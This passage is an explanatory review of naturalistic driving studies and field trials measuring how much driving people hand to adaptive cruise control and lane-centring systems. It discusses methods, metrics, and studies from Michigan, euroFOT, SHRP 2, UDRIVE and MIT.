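# Naturalistic driving studies of how much driving people hand to driver-assistance systems

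## What these studies measure and why it is hard

A naturalistic driving study records people's everyday driving for weeks or years, with no experimenter present and no set tasks. Researchers fit cameras and data recorders to the cars as unobtrusively as they can. Fridman, Brown and colleagues note in *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) that the large studies of the 2000s concentrated on the seconds around crashes and near-crashes. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also used this kind of equipment to study systems that control a car's speed, and later its steering, for long stretches of road. They want to know how much driving people hand to these systems, how closely they supervise them, and how they take back control.

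An ordinary commute contains all three. Suppose a driver lives 20 miles from work and her car can hold its speed, its distance from the car ahead and its place in the lane, but only above 40 mph and only where it can detect the lane markings. She drives three miles by hand on residential streets, then a fourth at 45 mph on a road where the markings are too worn for the system to switch on. She joins the motorway and drives for a mile before switching the system on. The car steers for the next five miles. She then reaches two miles of roadworks, which she drives through at 50 mph. The lane markings disappear there, so the system chimes and switches off, and she steers. After the roadworks she spends three miles in a queue that is moving too slowly for the system. When the queue clears, she uses the system for another four miles, until she brakes for her exit and it switches off. She drives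 the last mile by hand. By the evening she could not say accurately how many of those miles she drove herself.

### Who is driving

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows to keep a gap behind the car ahead. Lane centring, which can work at the same time, steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Engineers grade such functions on the six-level scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of transport engineers.

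| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot go on | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, on request | Limited |
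| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control or lane centring alone is Level 1, and the two together are Level 2. Conventional cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic. Automatic emergency braking is also Level 0 because it acts only for a moment.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does everything else. The system recognises only some of the objects and events on a road, so the driver has to notice others, such as debris in the lane or a police officer waving traffic aside. The driver supervises by watching both the road and the system, and corrects the system at once when it goes wrong. Someone who reads messages instead still has the driver's role, because SAE International assigns roles according to the design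 of the system. These roles are technical, and each country's law determines who is liable after a crash.

A Level 3 system does all of the driving under set conditions. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must stay receptive to a request to take over. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can notice when it rings without having watched it. When the system nears its limits, it issues the request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person responds. One example, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, began on parts of the German motorway network at up to 60 km/h, and a 2025 version works in flowing traffic at up to 95 km/h.

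The operating conditions in the table's last column are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed a system for. Engineers call them the operational design domain. All of them have to hold at once, so a motorway system that needs dry weather and clear markings is outside its operating conditions on a wet motorway, even if the markings are perfect. Level 3 systems have to enforce these limits themselves and refuse to engage beyond them, but Level 2 systems do not. Drivers can therefore use Level 2 assistance on roads it wasn't designed for, and a recorder that logs only "on" and "off" will count those miles with the rest.

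Automation levels make use harder to measure in two further ways. First, a level belongs to the function engaged at a given moment, not to the car. The commuter's car went from Level 0 to Level 2 and back twice in one morning. Because of such changes, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, prefer to speak of an operational level that changes during the drive. Researchers therefore need a continuous record of what was switched on, and a list of the car's equipment is not enough. Second, the maker assigns the level as a statement of design intent, and no outside test can establish it. In *Mixed-Function Automation in Naturalistic Settings*, Blanco, Russell and colleagues studied five car models around 2017. The cars' systems differed so much that the researchers thought it premature to call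 them all Level 2 and used a vaguer term of their own.

### How much driving the person hands over

The usual measure is the share of miles:

**share of miles = miles driven with the system engaged ÷ total miles of a stated kind**

The difficulty is choosing which total to use. In the hypothetical commute, the system was engaged for nine miles, which could be divided by at least three different totals.

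| Total in the denominator | Miles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All miles | 20 | 45% |
| Miles above the activation speed | 13 | 69% |
| Miles where the system was available | 10 | 90% |

All three figures are correct. The share of all miles describes how much of this person's driving the system does, but it depends heavily on where she lives. It would rise if she moved next to the motorway, even if her habits stayed the same. Dividing by miles above the activation speed excludes the residential streets and the queue, but still counts the roadworks and the road with worn markings, where she could not use the system. Dividing by available miles comes closest to measuring her willingness to use the system. It is also the hardest to compute, because the recorder has to capture whether the system would have engaged when she did not try it. This measure can also make a bad system look good, because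 a system that dropped out at every faded line would lose those miles from both the numerator and the denominator, and could still score 90 percent.

Some researchers measure the share of time instead of distance. At plausible speeds, the commute takes about 44 minutes, including 18 in the queue. The nine assisted miles take nine minutes, so the system was on for about a fifth of the time and almost half of the distance. Halin and colleagues report adaptive cruise control use as a percentage of the time the car was moving. This is sensible for their purpose, but readers can't compare it with a share of miles without knowing the speeds.

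Researchers who pool several drivers also have to choose how to weight them. If one person drives 2,000 miles with the system on for 80 percent of them, and another drives 200 miles with it on for 10 percent, the average of the two shares is 45 percent. The share of their combined miles is 74 percent, which mostly reflects the first driver.

The results depend on who takes part as much as on the arithmetic. Blanco and colleagues, most of them at Virginia Tech, set out to recruit 120 drivers from the Washington area and lend each of them a car for four weeks. They looked for people who drove at least 1,200 miles a month, with a round-trip commute of about 60 miles, and paid them more if they passed 1,200 miles during the study. They also lent them transponders for free use of toll lanes, partly so that they would reach the speeds at which the systems switch on. This produces a lot of assisted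 driving in a month, but it means that the Virginia Tech mileage figures describe heavy motorway users with unusually clear roads. Drivers in general probably use the systems for a smaller share of their miles.

### How closely the driver supervises

Cameras cannot record attention directly. Researchers infer it from where the driver's eyes point, where her hands are, whether she is holding a phone, and how she responds when something happens, and they rely most on her eyes. But a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and she can look away without neglecting her driving. People driving without assistance routinely glance at signs, mirrors and the radio, and SAE International accepts that watching the road does not require looking at it continuously. A count of glances away from the road during assisted driving therefore means little until researchers compare it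 with the same drivers' glances on similar roads without assistance.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant and leaving a human operator to deal with abnormal conditions can enlarge the problems with the operator that automation was meant to remove. The operator must now watch for something that hardly ever happens. Colyer (2020), in *Ironies of automation*, quotes Bainbridge's point that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and applies it to drivers who must take over in an emergency. The operator also gets less practice, and so less of the feedback that builds an understanding of the process, and needs time to work out what is going on before stepping in. These problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because watching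 it less often turns up a mistake. Halin and colleagues summarise later driving research as widely agreeing that automation lowers drivers' awareness of the situation and raises drowsiness and distraction. However, the half-hour limit goes back to vigilance studies of around 1950, and a motorway offers more to look at than a dial that never moves, so only observation of drivers can settle how far the limit applies to them.

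### How control returns

The commuter took back control twice, once when the system stopped by itself at the roadworks and once when she braked at the exit. A disengagement is the moment when a system stops controlling the car, whether the system initiates it, as at the roadworks, or the driver does, as at the exit. A takeover is the driver's resumption of control. Nothing had gone wrong at the exit. Adaptive cruise control and motorway Level 2 systems are what SAE International calls sub-trip features, which leave part of every trip to a human driver, so nearly every journey on which people use them includes at least one return of control by design. The number of disengagements is therefore a poor measure of failures.

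Researchers also have to determine what the car was signalling. Blanco and colleagues distinguish alerts, which mean the system has reached a limit and the driver must intervene, from prompts, such as reminders to put hands on the wheel, which come while the system is working normally. Both can appear on video as a light, a sound and a hand going to the wheel. An analyst who confused them would miscount the takeovers and misjudge how quickly drivers took over.

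### Five ways to find out

The cheapest method is to survey the commuter. A survey can reach thousands of people in a week, and it is the only one of the five methods that directly asks drivers what they believe about a system, whether they trust it, and why they leave it off. But it is a weak measure of use, because she has to remember many short episodes that she had no reason to notice, fit them to the answers on offer, and perhaps admit to a stranger that she reads messages while driving at 60 mph.

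Researchers can instead study drivers in a simulator, where every participant meets the same traffic and nobody gets hurt. Halin and colleagues had 29 people drive the same route six times, for about eight minutes each time, and let them switch adaptive cruise control on or off as they liked. Participants had it on for less of the time in complex traffic than in simpler traffic, while doing mental arithmetic made no significant difference. Because the researchers controlled both the traffic and the arithmetic, they could tell which one changed behaviour, which is not possible from recordings of ordinary trips. But in this simulator, pressing the brake while cruise control was engaged neither switched it off nor slowed the car, so drivers could not take back control by braking, as a commuter might when she reaches her exit. Eight minutes is also too short for anyone to grow bored or complacent.

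In an on-road experiment, participants drive a real car along a set route, so they all meet the same junctions, often with an experimenter beside them. Carsten, Kircher and Jamson (2013), in *Vehicle-based studies of driving in the real world*, recommend the method for questions that do not depend on long exposure, and for early work on a new system. They find mixed evidence on whether an observer changes how people drive. In one study people drove about 2 km/h slower with an experimenter in the car, while two others found no change. The method is close to useless for measuring the share of miles people drive with a system on, because drivers who are told to use a system don't show how often they would choose to.

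A field operational test is a large trial of a specific vehicle system in everyday traffic. Participants drive where and when they like, often in a car that the researchers lend them. Usually, the researchers keep the system off for the first weeks, called the baseline, then switch it on and look for changes. This is the best method for learning what a system does to ordinary driving, but it is expensive. According to Connected Automated Driving's *FESTA Handbook* (2024), a European manual for such trials, an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect requires either two groups of 400 drivers, one with the system and one without, or one group of 400 who drive both ways. Two groups of 75 are enough for a medium effect. Few trials have had hundreds of drivers per system. Other things also change between the baseline and the later weeks. The season changes, drivers get used to the car, and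 those who dislike the system may drop out, which would bias the later data toward drivers who like it.

A naturalistic study has no experimental control. Researchers record what drivers do, usually in their own cars, so it is well suited to measuring how often, where and for how long people use a system. It cannot strictly establish causes. Carsten and colleagues illustrate this with a finding that drivers had fewer critical incidents while talking on a mobile phone. Talking may keep their eyes on the road ahead, or they may make calls only when the road is easy. The problem is worse for assistance systems, because drivers switch them on mostly on motorways in flowing traffic, where driving by hand is also safest. A low rate of incidents with the system engaged may therefore be due to the road rather than the system. Participants are also volunteers who know about the cameras, although Blanco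 and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers seemed to adapt to them in less than an hour.

The last two methods overlap in practice. Connected Automated Driving places them on a continuum of experimental control, with a "naturalistic field operational test" in between. Changes in the cars have pushed research towards the uncontrolled end. Researchers could keep a prototype's assistance switched off for as long as they needed a baseline, but Carsten and colleagues observed in 2013 that it was becoming steadily harder to disable such systems in production cars and to decide what to compare them with. The Virginia Tech drivers had no baseline period and could use the steering and speed assistance from the day they collected the car.

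## Field tests of adaptive cruise control in the United States and Europe, 1996 to 2012

In the mid-1990s carmakers around the world were developing adaptive cruise control but had not tested it properly on ordinary customers. Researchers at the University of Michigan did so between July 1996 and September 1997, lending ten modified Chrysler Concorde saloons to volunteers, who drove them in place of their own cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sponsored the test. Fancher, Ervin and colleagues (1998), in NHTSA's *Intelligent Cruise Control Field Operational Test*, report how much people used the system and how their driving differed when it was on.

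### Ten cars and 108 drivers

Infrared sensors at the front of each car measured the distance to the vehicle ahead and how quickly it was changing. The system slowed the car by easing off the throttle and, if necessary, shifting from fourth gear to third. It could not use the brakes, so it could decelerate at only about 0.07 g, which is enough for routine following but far less than a firm stop requires. It also did not respond to anything moving at less than 30 percent of the car's own speed, including stationary traffic. The driver chose one of three following gaps, between about 1.1 and 2.1 seconds, and had to brake for whatever the system could not handle.

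The researchers drew 6,000 licence records at random from eight counties in south-eastern Michigan, removed people with poor driving records, and sent the rest postcards that left out the study's topic. From the 443 people who replied, they selected equal numbers of men and women in three age bands: 20 to 30, 40 to 50, and 60 to 70. The final analysis covers 108 drivers, 84 of whom had a car for two weeks and 24 for five. Half of the two-week drivers often used conventional cruise control and half rarely or never did. All of the five-week drivers used it often. Participants normally had to drive at least 8,000 miles a year, but they were closer to the general public than the heavy commuters in the later Virginia Tech study were.

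Adaptive cruise control stayed off for the first week. Participants drove by hand or with conventional cruise control, while the sensors recorded how closely they followed other cars. On a preset date the car replaced conventional cruise control with the adaptive kind, and from then on drivers could use that or drive by hand. After each trip the car sent a summary to the university over a mobile phone link. The researchers used these summaries to find faults and to see whether anyone was ignoring the new system, in which case they might contact the driver. Any such contact would have increased voluntary use slightly.

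### How much driving they handed over

The participants drove 114,044 miles in total, of which 35,033 were with adaptive cruise control, 10,764 with conventional cruise control and 68,247 by hand. Adaptive cruise control covered 31 percent of all miles, but that total includes the first week, when nobody could use it. Fancher and colleagues preferred to count only miles driven at speeds where the system worked, in the weeks when drivers had it, which gave a share of 53 percent. The equivalent share for conventional cruise control, in the one week it was available, was 35 percent.

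| Miles counted (35 to 85 mph unless stated) | Adaptive | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | 53% | 35% |
| Interstate highways (US motorways) | 62% | 40% |
| Other roads | 20% | 9% |
| Commuting trips | 37% | 25% |
| Median driver, 55 to 85 mph | 77% | 49% |
| Median driver, 35 to 55 mph | 17% | 4% |

These figures compare one week with the weeks that followed, because no driver had both kinds of cruise control at once and could choose between them. Some of the extra use could have been curiosity about a new device. The five-week drivers' share fell only from 56 percent in the first week with the system to 54 percent in the fourth, which is too small a drop for early curiosity to explain most of the difference. But these drivers already liked cruise control, and Fancher and colleagues accept that six months or a year might have given a different result. The two-week drivers, who had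 the system for only one week, averaged slightly more hours with it per week than the five-week drivers did. The researchers attributed this to people making the most of a short loan.

Drivers' use of adaptive cruise control depended most on speed. Above 65 mph, they had it on for about 77 percent of their miles. When speed averaged more than 55 mph, the average stretch with it on lasted 7.7 miles, compared with 4.4 miles for conventional cruise control. Eight stretches with the adaptive system ran for more than 100 miles. At lower speeds, the average stretch was under a mile because traffic lights and other cars interrupted its use. Commuters used it less, especially on the way home, when traffic was denser.

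Use also rose with age. Above 55 mph, and with the first week included, the youngest group used adaptive cruise control for 42 percent of their miles, the middle group for 50 percent and the oldest for 56 percent. Fancher and colleagues suspect that driving style explains much of this. Younger drivers tended to follow more closely and drive faster than surrounding traffic, so the system's minimum gap of 1.1 seconds held them back. The oldest five-week drivers used the system most, although their share at higher speeds fell from 84 percent in the first week of use to about 75 percent in the next three.

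Use of the system varied far more between individuals than between age groups. At 55 to 85 mph, one driver had it on for 8 percent of the available miles and another for 98 percent. Participants rated their comfort with the system at 5.75 out of 7 on average, but the researchers found no meaningful relationship between a person's rating and how much that person used it.

The recordings also provided the first evidence of how drivers supervised the system. Drivers ended about four in five stretches of adaptive cruise control by pressing the brake. When they braked because of a vehicle ahead, they slowed about twice as hard as when they interrupted conventional cruise control. The researchers thought drivers had learned to let the system respond first. Some drivers may also have relaxed because they could rely on feeling the car slow down as a warning that a gap was closing. This is plausible,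 but drivers also used the adaptive system in heavier traffic than they would tolerate with conventional cruise control, and heavier traffic leads to harder braking anyway. The recordings were not enough to determine which explanation was right. The cars' routine video, meant to document the road and traffic, covered only 2.5 seconds every five or ten minutes, and the researchers left it to later studies to find out whether drivers were watching the road less.

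### The trouble with comparing engaged and manual driving

Drivers choose when to use the system, which Fancher and colleagues call "a surprisingly significant, but perhaps obvious, point". This choice does not bias measurements of use, but it distorts any comparison of safety or fuel consumption between engaged and manual driving. On the roads the researchers could map, 83 percent of the miles driven with adaptive cruise control were on interstates, compared with 38 percent of the miles driven manually.

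A hypothetical example shows the size of the error. A driver covers 1,000 miles without the system as a baseline, then the same 1,000 miles with it available. Each time, she drives 600 miles on open roads, where she brakes hard once every 100 miles, and 400 miles in dense traffic, where she brakes hard five times every 100 miles. The system changes neither rate. She uses it for 500 of the open miles and 100 of the dense ones.

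| Driving counted | Miles | Hard braking events | Per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System engaged | 600 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Manual, same weeks | 400 | 16 | 4.0 |
| All driving, same weeks | 1,000 | 26 | 2.6 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 26 | 2.6 |

A system that has no effect appears to cut hard braking by 58 percent. A baseline alone does not fix this, because comparing her engaged miles with the whole baseline still shows a false reduction of 36 percent. The comparison has to cover all of her driving in both periods, including the manual miles in the second. This makes a real effect harder to detect. If the system halved her hard braking while engaged, her total would fall only from 26 events to 21, which a small trial could easily miss.

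The Michigan researchers had such a baseline for every driver, although it lasted only about five and a half days. Because they lent out the cars in turn over 14 months, the baseline periods did not all fall in one season. They lost several weeks in winter, when snow built up on the sensors, so the results cover less bad weather than Michigan drivers normally face.

Fancher and colleagues also tried to compare similar driving conditions by limiting much of their analysis to speeds above 55 mph, because 91 percent of the mapped distance at those speeds was on interstates. This removes most of the difference in road type but not the difference in traffic. Two drivers can both travel at 65 mph on the same interstate, one in an empty lane and the other in dense traffic. They describe speed as only a crude stand-in for traffic conditions.

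A cleverer comparison was between the car using adaptive cruise control and the car in front, which its sensors tracked while the system was on. Both cars were on the same road in the same weather and traffic. The car with the system sped up and slowed down much more gently than the one it was following. The researchers inferred that it probably used less fuel, but they did not measure fuel consumption. They also had to calculate the other car's speed by combining two measurements, and noise in either would make that car's driving look rougher than it was. The method cannot compare anything the sensors do not detect, such as where the other driver was looking.

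The results on following distance also need careful interpretation. The researchers classed 25 of the 108 participants as "hunter/tailgaters" because, when driving manually, they were unusually prone to drive fast or close to the car ahead. None of them drove that way with the system on. But the system's shortest gap was 1.1 seconds, and driving close meant staying within about 0.65 seconds, so the car could hardly have tailgated for long. Participants who wanted to tailgate could switch the system off and do so manually. Longer gaps also had a drawback, since an independent evaluation of the same test, summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2001), found that two-second settings could reduce road capacity.

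Nobody crashed while using the system, but 35,000 miles were too few to show much about its effect on safety. Fancher and colleagues remark that a few crashes with plausible explanations would have been more informative. To estimate the effect, *Safety Benefits Estimation of an Intelligent Cruise Control System* (1999) used the Michigan recordings in computer simulations of two situations that lead to rear-end crashes. It estimated that the system would prevent about 17 percent of rear-end crashes on US freeways if every vehicle had it. This figure depends on the simulated drivers reacting as real ones would in an emergency, and the field test contained almost no emergencies that could show how real drivers react.

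The University of Michigan's next test, of an Automotive Collision Avoidance System (ACAS), combined adaptive cruise control with a forward collision warning. Over 12 months, 96 drivers covered 137,000 miles in 11 Buick LeSabres, according to the researchers' report for NHTSA. The researchers found that drivers using adaptive cruise control spent less time within a second of the car ahead and overtook less, and they judged the system benign. This supports the earlier result but leaves the cause unclear. Drivers may overtake less because the system makes them content to follow, or they may switch it on when they don't intend to overtake. In *Performance of a Rear-End Crash Avoidance System in a Field Operational Test*, Najm and Koopmann (2006) used data from 66 of the drivers to examine how well the sensors distinguished vehicles in the car's path from those outside it.

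### From a question to a measurement

In 2008, researchers in an eight-month European project called FESTA wrote a handbook for field operational tests, which Connected Automated Driving now publishes. Its central idea is that researchers should decide what would count as an answer before they fit any equipment. The handbook sets out the steps in a fixed order, from the system to the performance indicator, a number that researchers can calculate from recorded data. The Michigan test took place a decade before the handbook was written, but its measurements are enough to work through an example.

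| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | Adaptive cruise control |
| Use case | Following another car on a motorway at more than 55 mph |
| Research question | Does the system change how closely people follow? |
| Hypothesis | Drivers spend a smaller share of their following time less than one second behind the car ahead when the system is available than in the baseline |
| Performance indicator | Following time at a headway below one second ÷ all following time |
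| Measurement | Distance to the car ahead and the driver's own speed |

Headway here is a time, and the calculation is simple:

**headway = distance to the car ahead ÷ own speed**

At 60 mph a car covers 88 feet per second, so a driver 79 feet behind another car has a headway of 0.9 seconds, and that time counts in the numerator. In the Michigan data, a driver was following if, roughly, the gap was growing or shrinking by no more than 5 feet per second, which leaves out cars that are rapidly catching up or falling behind. If a driver's headway was below one second for 8 of 40 minutes of following in the baseline, and for 5 of 50 minutes once she had the system, the indicator fell from 20 percent to 10 percent.

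The hypothesis refers to driving when the system is *available*, which includes the miles the driver still drives by hand. If it had said *engaged*, the minimum gap of 1.1 seconds would have almost guaranteed a positive result before the test began. Writing the chain down in advance makes this kind of mistake easier to catch. It also shows which signals the cars must record, so researchers can notice a missing range sensor before the driving starts rather than a year later.

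With a chain of this sort, researchers find only what they thought to look for. Fancher and colleagues believed that a field test should also provide "answers to questions no one thought or knew how to ask". Without starting from a hypothesis, they noticed, for example, that many drivers switched on adaptive cruise control well below their intended speed and then used the buttons to accelerate. The handbook has nevertheless lasted, and Connected Automated Driving (2024) offers a short version for pilot tests of automated driving, the field in which L3Pilot tested Level 3 cars.

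### euroFOT

The European Commission put almost €14 million into euroFOT, which ran from May 2008 to June 2012. Ford coordinated the consortium of 28 members, including carmakers, suppliers and universities. According to *The lifesaving real world results of intelligent vehicle systems*, from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, a thousand cars and trucks covered 35 million kilometres. The vehicles carried adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning, along with systems that regulated speed, monitored blind spots, warned of lane departures and sharp curves, and provided navigation and advice on saving fuel.

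Unlike the Michigan volunteers, many participants drove their own cars. Others leased cars for the trial or drove trucks for freight companies, according to euroFOT's *Deliverable D11.3* (2012). People who have paid for adaptive cruise control probably want to use it, so their habits are a better guide to early buyers than to drivers in general. Some participants only filled in questionnaires, while other vehicles recorded their signals continuously and some also had cameras and extra sensors. Many individual findings therefore come from far fewer vehicles than the total of a thousand.

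The U.S. Department of Transportation (2014) summarises the design as a three-month baseline followed by nine months with the systems on. A three-month baseline is much better than one of less than a week, because drivers have time to settle in and researchers can record more rare events. But three months is only about one season, so the weather may differ between the two phases unless vehicles start at different times of year.

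Drivers used adaptive cruise control for more than 51 percent of the distance they covered on motorways, according to Volvo figures in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The share on Michigan interstates was 62 percent, but the cars, roads and drivers differed, and the Michigan figure excludes miles driven below 35 mph. The length of the trial matters more than this difference, because four weeks had been too short for the Michigan researchers to rule out a later decline in use. Here, drivers who had the system for up to nine months still used it for about half of their motorway driving.

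The safety results are harder to interpret, partly because the published percentages measure different things. Adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning together reduced harsh braking by 67 percent, according to the title of a U.S. Department of Transportation summary. Automotive Fleet reports a reduction of up to 42 percent in the risk of hitting the vehicle ahead on a motorway. *Driver-Assist Technology Could Yield Big Savings*, another trade report, from Gardner Web, gives a projected reduction in injury crashes of about 6 percent for cars and 1 percent for trucks. These projected reductions are much smaller because most injury crashes are not rear-end collisions on motorways.

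It is also an estimate, not a count of crashes. In *Deliverable D11.3 Final Report*, Kessler, Etemad and colleagues (2012) explain that the researchers first identified the crashes a system might affect, then measured how safety-related behaviour changed between the baseline and the later phase, and finally scaled up the change to the 27 countries then in the EU. Each step adds an assumption. The biggest is that fewer near misses and less harsh braking mean proportionally fewer crashes, which may not be true if drivers with the system brake rarely but late.

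Gardner Web reports projected fuel savings of about 3 percent for cars and 2 percent for trucks, and attributes them to the three million vehicle-hours of delay that fewer crashes would prevent. That explanation cannot be right, because the EU had well over 200 million cars, so the time saved comes to less than a minute per car. Steadier driving like that recorded in Michigan is a more likely source of any saving that large. euroFOT estimated effects on traffic and fuel from the trial data, used traffic simulations to fill some of the gaps, and then scaled up the results.

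Two choices in the analysis affect how much of the 67 percent can be attributed to adaptive cruise control. First, the researchers tested it together with collision warning, which can also help when the driver is in control, so the trial gives a result only for the pair. Second, the figure depends on which miles are counted. If it covers all driving on comparable roads in both phases, it is strong evidence that the systems changed how people drove. If it covers only the miles with cruise control engaged, some of it comes from drivers having picked the easier stretches, as in the hypothetical example. Matching on road type and speed would reduce that error but not remove it, because drivers also switch the system off for reasons those measures don't capture, such as rain starting or a lorry being about to merge.

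## How cars were instrumented and recordings annotated, 2001 to 2019

The Michigan field test produced too little video to show whether drivers were watching the road. In the studies that followed, researchers filmed drivers continuously and had to extract measurements from tens of thousands of hours of video. At Virginia Tech, people annotated short segments around crashes and near-crashes, plus a sample of ordinary driving. Researchers at MIT used software to label whole trips because they wanted to know what drivers did during the long, uneventful stretches when the car was steering.

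### Finding crashes in two million miles

For the 100-Car study, Virginia Tech researchers put recorders in 78 privately owned vehicles and 22 leased ones around Washington for 12 to 13 months. Owners received $125 a month. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) lists 109 main drivers and 132 relatives and friends who sometimes drove the same cars. Together they drove about two million miles in more than 40,000 hours.

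Five cameras in each car filmed the driver's face, the road ahead, the road behind, the passenger side of the car, and the driver's hands from over the shoulder. Radar units behind plastic number plates measured the distance to other vehicles, and drivers could press a button above the mirror when something unusual happened. To collect the recordings, staff phoned a car's recorder to find out where the car was, drove there and plugged a cable into a socket near the rear number plate.

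Nobody could watch all of this video, so the researchers searched the sensor data for signs of danger. They called each search rule a trigger. One rule flagged any braking or acceleration of at least 0.6 g. Another flagged anything above 0.5 g if the time to collision was four seconds or less:

**time to collision = distance to the vehicle ahead ÷ closing speed**

A driver 88 feet behind another car and gaining on it at 15 mph, or 22 feet per second, has a time to collision of four seconds.

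The researchers began with very loose thresholds, had annotators view everything these flagged, and tightened them step by step. They hoped to miss fewer than 10 percent of real events while keeping false alarms below 30 percent. But ordinary drivers brake and steer much less uniformly than the lorry drivers in Virginia Tech's earlier studies, and the researchers accepted many false alarms in order to miss very few real events. Annotators viewed more than 110,000 flagged moments and kept 10,548, including 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes with complete data. For each event they kept, they watched 90 seconds of video, starting a minute before the trigger.

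Dingus and colleagues concluded that software could not yet identify near-crashes without human help, because cars moved in almost the same way during near-crashes as in common, harmless situations. For example, a driver may brake as hard for a traffic light she noticed late as for a child in the road.

### SHRP 2 and the need for a baseline

The 100-Car study was also a pilot for a much larger one, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) in the United States. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports that about 3,400 drivers at six sites took part in their own vehicles between 2010 and 2013. They drove about 35 million miles, and *Overview: The SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study* reports more than a million hours of video. Virginia Tech again ran triggers over the recordings, and people checked what the triggers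 flagged.

| Trigger | Threshold | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 0.65 g | 22% |
| Button pressed by the driver | None | 15% |
| Braking on a motorway | 0.3 g | 8% |
| Anti-lock brakes activating | None | 4% |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.75 g for 0.2 seconds | 2% |
| Hard acceleration | 0.5 g | 2% |

The confirmed flags include conflicts too mild to count as near-crashes. By 2016 the search had produced 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Only 271 of the crashes were serious enough that they would probably have required a police report, and 637 were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb on a tight turn. Hankey and colleagues correctly expected that many near-crashes remained undetected. A later paper, *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods*, reports more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes.

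Such triggers are poorly suited to studying driver assistance. A driver who takes over from cruise control on a clear motorway may slow the car at only 0.1 g, which none of these thresholds would flag. She may also look at her phone for ten seconds while the car steers, with no change in how the car moves.

A collection of crashes also cannot show which behaviours are dangerous. Hankey and colleagues give the example of checking the mirrors, which drivers often do shortly before a crash because they do it often all the time. Researchers therefore compare the crashes with baseline epochs, which are samples of ordinary driving, and usually express the result as an odds ratio:

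**odds ratio = (crashes with the behaviour ÷ crashes without it) ÷ (baselines with it ÷ baselines without it)**

Suppose drivers were reading a phone in 20 of 200 crashes and in 400 of 20,000 baseline epochs. The odds ratio is (20 ÷ 180) ÷ (400 ÷ 19,600), or about 5.4, so reading a phone is much more common before crashes than in ordinary driving. If they were checking a mirror in 40 of the crashes and 4,000 of the baseline epochs, the ratio would be 1.

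Virginia Tech drew 20,000 baseline epochs at random, in proportion to the time each person spent driving above 5 mph, with at least one from every driver. Random sampling lets researchers estimate how common any behaviour is. The team had also considered matching each crash with several ordinary moments that shared its road type, weather or time of day. Matching isolates a particular risk better, but it cannot show how common the behaviour is, and experts find it hard to agree on what to match. Researchers comparing assisted with manual driving face the same choice, because a random baseline includes plenty of town driving, where few people use assistance.

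### UDRIVE and the two-second error

The European counterpart, UDRIVE, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its main dataset contains 38,157 hours of driving by 192 car drivers in five countries, as well as recordings of lorries and scooters (Bärgman, van Nes and colleagues, 2017, *The UDRIVE dataset and key analysis results*). The recorder could handle eight video streams and about 270 other signals. All the cars were Renaults, so the results may not hold for drivers of other makes.

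UDRIVE's researchers are unusually frank about their equipment and data problems. Some cameras were upside down, and some recorders restarted mid-trip and split the trip in two. The suppliers of the vehicle signals documented them poorly, so researchers could not always tell a measurement from an unexplained error code. The worst fault for studying takeovers was that video could be out of step with the other signals by up to two seconds in cars and six in lorries.

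Suppose a driver looks down at her phone for 1.5 seconds and looks up just as a warning sounds. If the video lags by two seconds, she will seem to have looked down half a second after the warning. An analyst would record that she was attentive before the warning and distracted after it, when the reverse was true. Bärgman and colleagues recommend checking and correcting the alignment separately for each analysis. UDRIVE's analysts estimated that they spent 75 percent of their time on this and other data preparation, not counting annotation, and 13 percent on statistics.

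### MIT's drivers and cars

MIT's Advanced Vehicle Technology (AVT) study was designed around automation from the start. Fridman and colleagues report that by 2019 it had 122 drivers and 29 vehicles, which had covered 511,638 miles and recorded 7.1 billion frames of video. The vehicles were 23 Teslas and two each from Volvo, Range Rover and Cadillac. MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025) reports that the collection had grown to hundreds of terabytes by the study's tenth anniversary, but gives no new count of drivers or miles.

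One group of participants drove their own cars for more than a year. MIT recruited them through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth, and paid them for their time. People recruited this way are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than the average owner, and the average Tesla owner in those years was already an early adopter.

The other group borrowed a car from MIT for about four weeks. Their commutes had to include particular motorways, and they had to pass a check of their criminal and driving records. Before taking the car, they had about 90 minutes of training, then spent at least half an hour on a motorway with a researcher who answered questions. They filled in questionnaires only before and after the month, so that the questions would not change how they drove.

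The year-long recordings are better for studying settled habits, and the month-long ones for studying how people learn to use a system. The drivers who borrowed cars got half an hour of coaching on the motorway, which few buyers get. They therefore probably understood the limits of their systems better than most new owners do, and may have used them more correctly.

### The recorder and its clock

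MIT's recorder, RIDER, sits in the boot and contains a cheap single-board computer. It connects to the controller area network, the wiring over which a car's components exchange messages about speed, steering and braking. A small circuit switches the recorder on when messages start, and the recorder closes its files and shuts down when they stop, so the driver cannot forget to start recording. RIDER can receive messages from the car but not send any, so it cannot interfere with the brakes or steering.

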